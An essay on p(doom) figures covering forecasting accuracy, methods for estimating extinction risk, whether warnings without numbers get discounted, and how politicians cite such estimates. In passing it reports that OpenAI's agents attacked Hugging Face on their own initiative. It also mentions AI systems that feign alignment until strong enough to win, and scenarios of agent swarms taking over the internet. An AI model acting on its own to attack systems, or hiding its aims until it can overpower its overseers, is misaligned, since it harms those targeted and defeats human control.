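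Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, you should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

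The 50% figure depends on how you divide the future into outcomes. If the outcomes are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", a totally ignorant person would give each 50%. If they are "AI kills everyone", "AI disempowers everyone" and "neither", that person would give each 33%, which makes the chance of some catastrophe 67%. So total ignorance doesn't determine a single probability, though Alexander's main point, that nobody is totally ignorant, still holds.

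The world's long survival is also weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe this problem, known as the anthropic shadow, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. If a catastrophe had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so people will always find a history without one, however dangerous the past was. The same problem affects Shendruk's remark that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and been wrong every time.

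Alexander estimates a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100. To reach 20% from the low rate at which technologies have destroyed the world, he has to judge how much AI differs from other technologies. Samotsvety's record of forecasting impeachments is weak evidence of how well anyone makes that judgement.

### Far away and very small

Existential risk estimates concern events much further off than most of those that forecasters have a good record of predicting. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred. According to Beard and colleagues, superforecasters' advantage shrank significantly when they predicted more than 12 months ahead. It is unclear whether this was a limit of their ability or whether nobody can predict that far ahead. Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also become significantly biased when the event is a long way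 off.

The events may also be very unlikely, which makes errors in forecasting them hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the truth. The other does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the truthful forecaster had the better record under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

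The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.2% and a cautious forecaster says 1%. Her expected penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.002)², or 0.000064. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, thousands of times as much. Only one question in a hundred is about an event with a chance below 1%.

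These totals assume that the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A determined institute could ask that many such questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of error undetectable. But skill at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies might not carry over to AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, you wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

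They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster does better to lean high. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. You get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is much higher than the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.3%.

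But 5% is the right answer for anyone who has to make a decision. If the two possibilities really are equally believable, a bookmaker who set odds at 0.3% would lose money over many such bets. The 5% is too high only if the 10% deserves less than half the weight, and the scoring rule doesn't affect how much weight it deserves.

### Ten methods for quantifying extinction

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to pandemics, rather than focusing on AI. They sorted the methods behind these claims into ten families and rated each family on its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

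| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple model based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network (a map of causes, with a probability for each link) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
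| Adapted scientific model, such as a climate model | High | High | Very low | High |

Most famous p(doom) figures are one person's opinion, and AI Impacts' medians come from surveys. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues found relied on subjective opinion, though many of their sources on other hazards did too. For AI they recommended structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again.

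Better data doesn't guarantee agreement. Two teams estimated the chance that research on flu viruses would start a pandemic, and both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million, a wider gap than the one between Carlsmith's most and least worried reviewers. Laboratory accidents, unlike AI catastrophes, have happened before, so a record of past cases isn't enough to make an estimate reliable.

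Beard and colleagues are most critical of how researchers present their figures. Most people could learn to state how unsure they are in a few hours with free training tools, yet few experts who publish estimates appear to have done so. Beard and colleagues think experts are protecting their reputations, because admitting uncertainty may make them look less credible and setting out their reasoning makes mistakes easier to find. They add that the media and policymakers welcome a famous person's estimate, and that people often accept it more readily than a group's. If they are right, the estimates that spread most easily are among the least rigorous. Experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that admitting uncertainty harms credibility less than experts fear, at least when the speaker gives a number or a range.

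Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in the same journal, and describes his paper in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. He also thought that a probability of existential catastrophe means little until you say how severe an event must be to count as one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) answered him in *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accepted the trade-off between quality and ease of use but argued that researchers could easily improve both.

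Baum points out that people don't always need a probability estimate. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. People often make big decisions without an estimate, and they often care less about the number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

Few actions on AI have no downside, but his idea extends to actions with a small one. Suppose a policy would halve the risk, at a cost equal to some share of what a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth adopting if that share is less than half your p(doom). A rule about testing AI systems, if it costs 0.1%, is then worthwhile for anyone whose p(doom) is above 0.2%. An international halt to AI development, if it costs 5%, is worthwhile only for those above 10%. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% can therefore agree on the testing rule without settling their argument, but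 deciding on the halt requires an estimate accurate to within about a factor of two, which nobody has shown they can provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that some people escape this calculation by treating extinction as infinitely bad. Any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice to prevent it, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell would last forever. A commenter on King's post thought this kind of reasoning had already hurt the cause, because many people used to dismiss talk of existential risk as mathematical blackmail that multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. The commenter thought the biggest improvement was to argue that the probability isn't tiny. That argument needs a figure, though "at least a few per cent" would be enough.

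### Badges and small talk

An estimate could be well founded and still be a bad thing to repeat. King thinks subjective probabilities are meaningful and has defended them in *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he objects to the term and the setting in which it is used. He thinks p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. People who worry about AI are delighted when somebody powerful uses it, and their opponents reply with "doomer". Some people now announce a high figure to show whose side they are on, which corrupts the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with King about the danger, independently noticed the same thing.

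King also expects the numbers to backfire with the public. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of extinction by AI odd, and may reject both for good if they meet them together. He would rather get people used to probabilities in harmless settings, such as saying "60% I'll go to the party". He would tell a general audience that companies are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. In his view, campaigners made the world take nuclear war, asteroids and climate change seriously while keeping most of their probabilities in academic work.

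He called this speculation, based on many arguments on Twitter, and offered no test of it. One reader objected that people can answer "it's risky" by saying that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to counter without a probability. Dropping the term p(doom) would leave in place the belief that AI may well kill everyone, which the same reader considered a much stronger badge than the term and much easier to mock.

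Tim Harford, a columnist for the Financial Times, asked in September 2026 what such forecasts are for. Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Many forecasts are small talk, and others are attempts to get attention or build a reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson had little success applying Newton's physics to the economy, but did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

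### Ranges, conditions and confidence

The simplest remedy for false precision is to give a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI but preferred to present a whole spread of possible values, because averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the earlier example of 0.01% or 10%, giving the range reveals that you think the danger is either negligible or grave, and that some future discovery could show which, while "about 5%" hides this. But a minister choosing a policy still has to act on something like the average, so she needs both the average and the range.

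A range can also be too wide. Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying all the low estimates together and all the high ones together, because several quantities are less likely to be extreme at once than one is. Carlsmith calculated his range of 1% to 40% this way. If his premises are partly independent, the plausible range for his total is narrower.

Stating the time span and outcome takes only a few words, and would have prevented several of the errors in reports of Hubinger's figure. It is harder to state what people are assumed to do about the risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids, where we can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes and then work out how much a defence would help. Climate scientists can likewise model a world without new policies. With AI, it is hard to describe a world where nobody does anything about the risk,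 because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making products people will buy. Christiano's estimate of something like 50% for a takeover without any effort to prevent it therefore depends on a scenario that is very hard to specify.

Beard and colleagues recommend following the IPCC, which states both how likely something is and how confident the scientists are, based on the evidence and how far they agree. Readers would then already have the answer to the question that Alexander would leave them to ask. Hubinger's claim might become "above 10%, with low confidence, because there is little evidence and experts disagree widely". The extra words would probably be lost before the claim reached a headline, as "more than" was, although some newspapers would keep them.

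Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their reasoning and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the average of researchers' guesses.

### Smaller disasters

Forecasters can also ask about events they will live to see. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are, or may become, frequent enough for observers to score the forecasts.

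The AI forecasters estimate a less than 0.5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%. Hubinger put the chance that all humans will die by 2036 at more than 10%. Since everyone dying would include a billion people dying, his estimate implies a chance of losing a billion people by 2036 that is more than twice the AI forecasters' figure for 2050. By 2030, the results for smaller losses may show whose estimates deserve more trust.

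Near misses can help in the same way. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that has a 0.4% chance of striking each year. A century of records has a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of containing no strike, and a naive analyst might conclude that the risk is close to zero. Counting the asteroids that passed nearby gives a much better estimate. The hack of Hugging Face might count as a near miss for AI, but only if small incidents and extinction have the same causes. Asteroids meet this condition because large and small ones follow the same physics. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would cause no small disasters beforehand, so people who expect that kind of failure will learn little from a decade without incidents.

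Questions that are both clear and important are also hard to find. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the site had defined intelligence by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, asking which developments would change their estimates of the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions. An outsider can learn more from answers to such questions than from another p(doom), because the answers show what each side expects to happen first.

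### No number at all

A speaker can also leave the number out. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to "cut the charade of quantification." They strongly disagree with the one-sentence statement of 2023 but admire its bluntness. Harford would put more effort into imagining what might happen. He retells the story of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes, laptops or game consoles would supply it. Even an accurate total wouldn't have helped them, and he thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer. Similarly, a correct p(doom) wouldn't help a government that had no idea which disaster to prepare for.

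In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023). He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". Within days people were sharing news articles that quoted those two words, often without the question or the joke.

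## Are arguments without numbers discounted?

The discounting claim is that readers give less weight to a long analysis that ends with "this could be catastrophic" than to an equally well-argued one that ends with a figure such as 10%. Hinton's "not inconceivable" spread without a percentage, but two words from a famous scientist are easy to repeat. A long analysis without a figure may spread less easily.

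Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, made an early version of the claim in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He warned that jurors who heard some evidence as a probability and the rest as testimony would let the number crowd out everything else, which he called "the dwarfing of soft variables". A year later, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described a similar habit among managers, who measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, and eventually act as if it didn't exist. People now call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary whose department tracked the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead.

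Both men were writing about cases where something with a number competed with something without one, as in the experiments on quantification fixation, and not about a warning that someone reads on its own. So if readers discount unnumbered arguments about AI, the effect should be strongest among people who compare figures for a living, such as forecasters and the staff of grant-making foundations.

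Some discounting would be fair, because a reader may suspect that an author who writes "could" has a low probability in mind and would have stated a high one. Buyers similarly assume that a used car's mileage is high if the ad omits it. But authors sometimes leave the number out for other reasons, such as wanting many people with different estimates to sign the same statement.

### A gap in the sum

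Suppose a foundation has £10 million to give away. A malaria charity can save a life for £4,000, so it would save 2,500 people. An AI safety laboratory would use the money to help prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The foundation thinks this would remove a millionth of the risk, however large the risk is. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × 0.000001 × p, or 8,000p.

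If p is 5%, the laboratory saves 400 lives on average and the charity should get the money. If p is 50%, the laboratory saves 4,000 and should get the money instead. The two are equal when p is about 31%. If the laboratory's staff write only that AI could be catastrophic, the foundation can't calculate how many lives the laboratory would save. It can use its own estimate of p or leave the laboratory out of the comparison. Leaving it out discounts the staff's argument severely, because it amounts to setting p at zero, and hardly anyone believes p is zero.

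The foundation also needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove. If it would remove only one ten-millionth, the charity would be the better choice even if the catastrophe were certain. Interviewers who ask experts for their p(doom) almost never ask for this number, so even a precise p(doom) would not let the foundation finish the calculation.

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on the probability that AGI arrives by the start of 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The estimates of the employees who judged the essays ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first and from about 5% to 50% for the second. If AGI were sure to arrive by 2070, the least worried judge would fund the malaria charity in my example and the most worried would fund the laboratory.

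Changing a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or the threat from it counted for 67% of the decision, and clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs for 33%. An essay without a number could win because the rules were about the judges' probabilities, not the author's. An author could also help by identifying a crux that showed what to research next.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners out of 135 entries. Only one of the six titles contains a probability, David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, about AI systems that pretend to share people's goals. Some people who worry about AI argue by analogy with human evolution that a system's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour, and Quintin Pope won a first prize for an essay arguing that evolution is no evidence for this. An essay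 may still contain a probability when its title doesn't, though, as Bates's 1.6% came from a winning essay with no figure in its title.

Finding out whether the judges discounted essays without numbers would require sorting the 129 losing entries by whether they used numbers and comparing their marks. The judges do seem to have valued clear claims. Schukraft writes that they sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, which made it easier for others to engage with. An essay can make its claims clear with or without numbers.

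Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, more than any essay won. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". That looks like a preference for numbers, although the four-month tournament also took far more work than an essay. When a reader asked whether the mostly sceptical winners had made Open Philanthropy less worried, Schukraft answered on its behalf that they hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton".

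An earlier contest tied its prizes more closely to probability estimates. The Future Fund, a foundation that has since closed, offered $1.5 million to anyone who moved its probability of catastrophe from misaligned AGI below 3% or above 75%. An author who wrote a new standard reference on the question without moving the estimate that far could win $200,000.

### What spread without a figure

Outside such contests, some of the most successful warnings about AI contain no probability. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out in May 2023, among them Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war partly substitutes for a number, because a minister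 who knows what her government spends on pandemics can judge roughly what the signatories wanted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is a harder case because it is a long argument without famous signatories. It argues that people have influence today partly because economies need their work, states need their taxes and soldiers, and cultures need their attention. If AI replaces people in all these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve them, and people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it. A machine learning conference accepted a version of the paper, so at least some expert readers took it seriously.

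The probability of gradual disempowerment would be difficult to estimate because no single event marks the loss of human control. A forecaster would first have to choose a threshold, such as a certain share of income going to people. But when other risks have numbers, a risk without one can be overlooked. Anyone who takes Carlsmith's 5% as the whole risk from AI unknowingly treats the probability of gradual disempowerment as zero, which is the mistake that Tribe and Yankelovich described.

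The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's New York Times bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives no percentage because it presents extinction as nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence could fully agree with that claim and still have a p(doom) of 5%. A grantmaker can use the claim in a calculation by treating the conditional probability as nearly 1 and separately estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

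### A letter that left the odds out

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing it down, in case they are needed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). By a rough count on the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

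Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and right. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), he argues that there is a trade-off between how fully a letter describes the danger and who will sign it. By leaving out the full extent of the threat, the organisers let people sign without endorsing any particular view of it. Including a figure would have lost them signatures. If the companies' staff think like the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, nearly half of them would have disagreed with a letter that put the risk at 10% or more.

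Soares, reviewing the letter line by line, thought this conceded too much. The organisers opened by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed", and he called that one way of saying that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also suspected that readers and signatories would understand the same words differently. A member of the public might take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems that break into companies, while some signatories were thinking of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, and defended it.

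Leaving out a number probably gained the letter signatures and weakened its message, but the letter still got attention. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Six weeks later Amodei borrowed its name for an essay, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

Forecasters didn't ignore the letter either. Forecasting sites usually accept only a probability or a date, so an argument affects the forecast only after somebody converts it into one. Kokotajlo did that within a day or so by revising the rough probabilities he had published for five ways the world might handle advanced AI. He became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. He called the figures guesses and said he found it valuable to write them down, make them consistent and adjust them as evidence arrives. The letter contained no new argument about the danger, so he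 presumably changed his mind because of who had been willing to sign.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing AI development because AI is increasingly speeding up its own improvement and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. He attaches no probability of catastrophe to either reason, though he does use other numbers. He worries that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, but doesn't estimate by how much.

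Newspapers repeated the numbers Amodei did give. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* included both the 6–12 months and the hundreds of billions, although it reduced the takeover of the internet to the creation of "persistent botnets" (networks of hijacked computers). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), from Argentina, presented the essay alongside an estimate of more than 10% by Hubinger, one of Amodei's employees, so its readers saw a probability even though Amodei hadn't given one.

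Amodei's essay gave no percentage, but powerful people still responded to it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours. Amodei later wrote that the White House's accord with AI companies had recommended steps similar to his first proposal, which would place independent evaluators inside each company. However, Amodei ran a leading AI company, so the heads of the others would have had to respond to whatever he wrote.

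### Ten warnings side by side

| Work | Probability of catastrophe | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | None | More than 350 signatories at launch; von der Leyen quoted it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | None | A machine learning conference accepted a version |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | No figure, but near-certainty if anybody builds superintelligence | New York Times bestseller |
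| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | 1,324 signatories; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Coxon's resignation post, September 2026 | None | More than 110 million views |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | None in its two reasons for slowing down | Three rival companies' heads endorsed it |
| Ord's *The Precipice*, 2020 | 10% from AI within 100 years | Britain's prime minister quoted Ord, but not the number, at the United Nations in 2021 |
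| Carlsmith's report, 2021 | 5%, later above 10% | Twelve published reviews; 21 superforecasters answered its questions |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Dates instead | Almost a million visitors in a few weeks; Vance appeared to refer to it |
| Hubinger's post, September 2026 | Above 10% | Headlines in several countries |

The works without numbers did at least as well as those with them, which rules out a strong form of the discounting claim, that nobody notices a warning without a figure. Axios counted the views of Coxon's post within about a day of his resignation, but it also thought that Hubinger's public support had made the warning "vastly more explosive".

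The table can't show whether a number helps or hurts, because it includes only well-known works, and nobody has counted the warnings that failed to become well known. Suppose authors published 1,000 warnings without a number and 100 with one, and ten of each became famous. A list of the famous ones would include equal numbers of both kinds, even though a warning with a number was ten times as likely to become famous. If authors had published 100 of each, the list would look the same, but the two kinds would have been equally likely to become famous.

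The rows also measure different things. Viewing a post on X takes a second, while signing a letter about your employer's industry may put your job at risk. Comparing citations would be no fairer, since scholars cite papers and reports far more readily than open letters, and a post on X may get millions of readers and no citations.

Events explain some of the successes better than wording does. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast conversation between technology writers, the hosts ask why the hack of Hugging Face got the public's attention when years of talk about extinction hadn't. Jasmine Sun answers that the public was already angry about data centres, and that this anger merged with fear of rogue AI agents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and then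 spoke of having to pace AI development. OpenAI disclosed the hack a week before the letter came out. The same letter, with or without a percentage, would probably have had fewer signatures in June.

### Arguing about the figure

A number can also make a warning easier to dismiss. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he really hated the term and then gave 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* opened by observing that one in four is much better than the odds in most casino games, before it explained what Amodei feared. Amodei had added that there was a 75% chance of things going really, really well, and the writer thought he seemed unconcerned.

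Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and Hinton's of 10–20% drew similar responses. A critic can reject a number in one sentence, which is much quicker than answering the argument behind it.

Amodei's 2026 essay, which gave no percentage, drew different objections. A columnist in The New Indian Express pointed out that his proposed "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement borrows from treaties on nuclear missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. That is a serious problem for the plan, and the columnist raised it without arguing about odds. But leaving out the percentage didn't stop others from dismissing Amodei. Within 72 hours President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

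In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since explained why he dislikes thinking in odds. He rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and writes that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". A commenter on King's post had similarly objected to treating the risk as a constant.

This is a good objection to a single p(doom), but it doesn't justify giving no number. "Very small" might mean one in a million or 1%, and a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He also thinks that even the best practice Anthropic has in mind is badly inadequate. The dispute would be much clearer if Amodei gave two values of p(doom), for example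 25% if companies carry on as they are and 2% if governments adopt his proposals. Mowshowitz could then answer that the 2% estimate is too low, or that even a 2% risk is too much.

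## What do legislators, regulators and AI companies do with the numbers?

On 24 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that, according to Geoffrey Hinton, there was "a 10- to 20-percent chance" that AI systems would "wipe us out". A few minutes later Sanders called it "a real chance". He gave at least four speeches on AI in the Senate that year, and the record of only one includes a probability of catastrophe.

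| Date | How Sanders described the danger | Some figures he gave on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | "A real chance" that people lose control to AI | Nearly 100 million American jobs at risk; $670 billion a year spent on data centres |
| 24 March | Hinton's 10–20%, then "a real chance" | 42% of new graduates underemployed; 1.6 million homes' worth of electricity for one data centre |
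| 22 June | "Potentially catastrophic consequences" if AI escapes human control | 63% of Americans in favour of a pause on new data centres |
| 2 December | "A real possibility" that AI threatens humanity's existence | 70% of Americans against a data centre in their area; 81% who think Congress does too little on AI |

The Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of debates, covers the first three speeches, and press reports cover the fourth. Sanders cited Hinton in all four, so he had the figure available but usually left it out.

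In December Sanders quoted Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. He also quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He didn't give Hubinger's own estimate of more than 10%, at least in the accounts by Yeni Şafak, Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, and the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). Common Dreams had printed the quotation and the estimate together in September. On X, Sanders wrote that AI's creators see "a significant chance" of it eliminating our species.

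Sanders may have found "a real possibility" easier to defend than a number. A senator who quotes 10–20% can expect a colleague to ask how Hinton worked it out, while someone who disputes "a real possibility" has to argue that there is no such possibility. His case in December didn't need a figure either. He said he would "rather be safe than sorry", and compared AI with an unsafe toy or a restaurant that makes its customers ill. But regulators recall a toy or close a restaurant after somebody has been hurt, whereas Sanders was asking Congress to act on a forecast of extinction. A colleague deciding how seriously to take that forecast would need some idea of the odds.

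He does use other numbers, and he garbles them as journalists do. In both February and March he reported the view of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. In March, according to the Congressional Record, he concluded that it would have 100 times the impact. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is 100 times as much change per year, but the total is only ten times as large. In February he also said that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR had reported in January that it had doubled about every three months since 2024, so his figure understated the pace of AI's progress.

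Sanders called AI a national emergency in his December speech, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. His bill to ban superintelligence hadn't moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Its prospects have improved a little because the Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders, who sits with them, plans to reintroduce it in January. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) describes the speech as part of a political strategy centred on human survival. Most of the numbers Sanders used for that strategy were about voters, who can remove the senators he was trying to persuade.

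### Congress in September 2026

Congress had paid the subject far more attention in September. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals in the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session of Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

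The article attributes the change of mood to Coxon's post, which gave no probability, and doesn't mention Hubinger's figure. It quotes a policy adviser, Sam Silverman, who thought that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. If he was right, the speaker mattered more than anything measurable in the message.

The dates are also evidence against Hubinger's number having caused these bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists the main ones. Two of them, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, date from 23 July, just after OpenAI admitted its part in the hack. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that no prominent American politician had previously called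 for an outright ban. The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 9 September, and its sponsors cited the hack. Hubinger's figure may have helped attract later supporters, but these bills' sponsors were already at work.

The concern also changed when it reached Congress. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about AI systems that nobody can control, but Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill, on which Cruz hoped to make progress, is about nuclear and biological threats that AI makes easier. Lawmakers already know what a biological attack is, and agencies already exist to prevent one. An estimated probability of human extinction doesn't measure that narrower risk.

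Opponents mostly questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Cruz, despite his alarm, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI policy, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said only that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before its election break.

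None of these replies depends on whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A better estimate won't persuade people who think a warning is a political trick. Jensen Huang, by contrast, attacked Hinton's 10–20% estimate for having no scientific basis, so he might, in principle, accept a figure that had one.

### What lawmakers hear in briefings

Probabilities are more common in the meetings where experts brief politicians. In spring 2026 Sanders held a public discussion with four scientists from the United States and China. All four agreed that prominent warnings, including Hinton's 10–20%, were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the risk "a lot higher than 20%". His estimate was for the collapse of civilisation if nobody regulates AI, while Hinton's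 is for AI wiping out humanity. A senator who took both as estimates of the same thing might overestimate how much Tegmark and Hinton disagreed.

Hinton and Tegmark were also due to brief lawmakers in September with Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Common Dreams introduced Hinton by citing his figure, which it said covered the next three decades.

Campaigners have published little evidence on whether probability estimates help in meetings with politicians. The fullest account comes from ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a LessWrong post of May 2025, Leticia García Martínez describes about six months of meetings with British parliamentarians. Few of them knew much about the risk, and her cold emails led to more meetings than she had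 expected. Much of her advice is about speaking plainly and citing people whom politicians will find credible.

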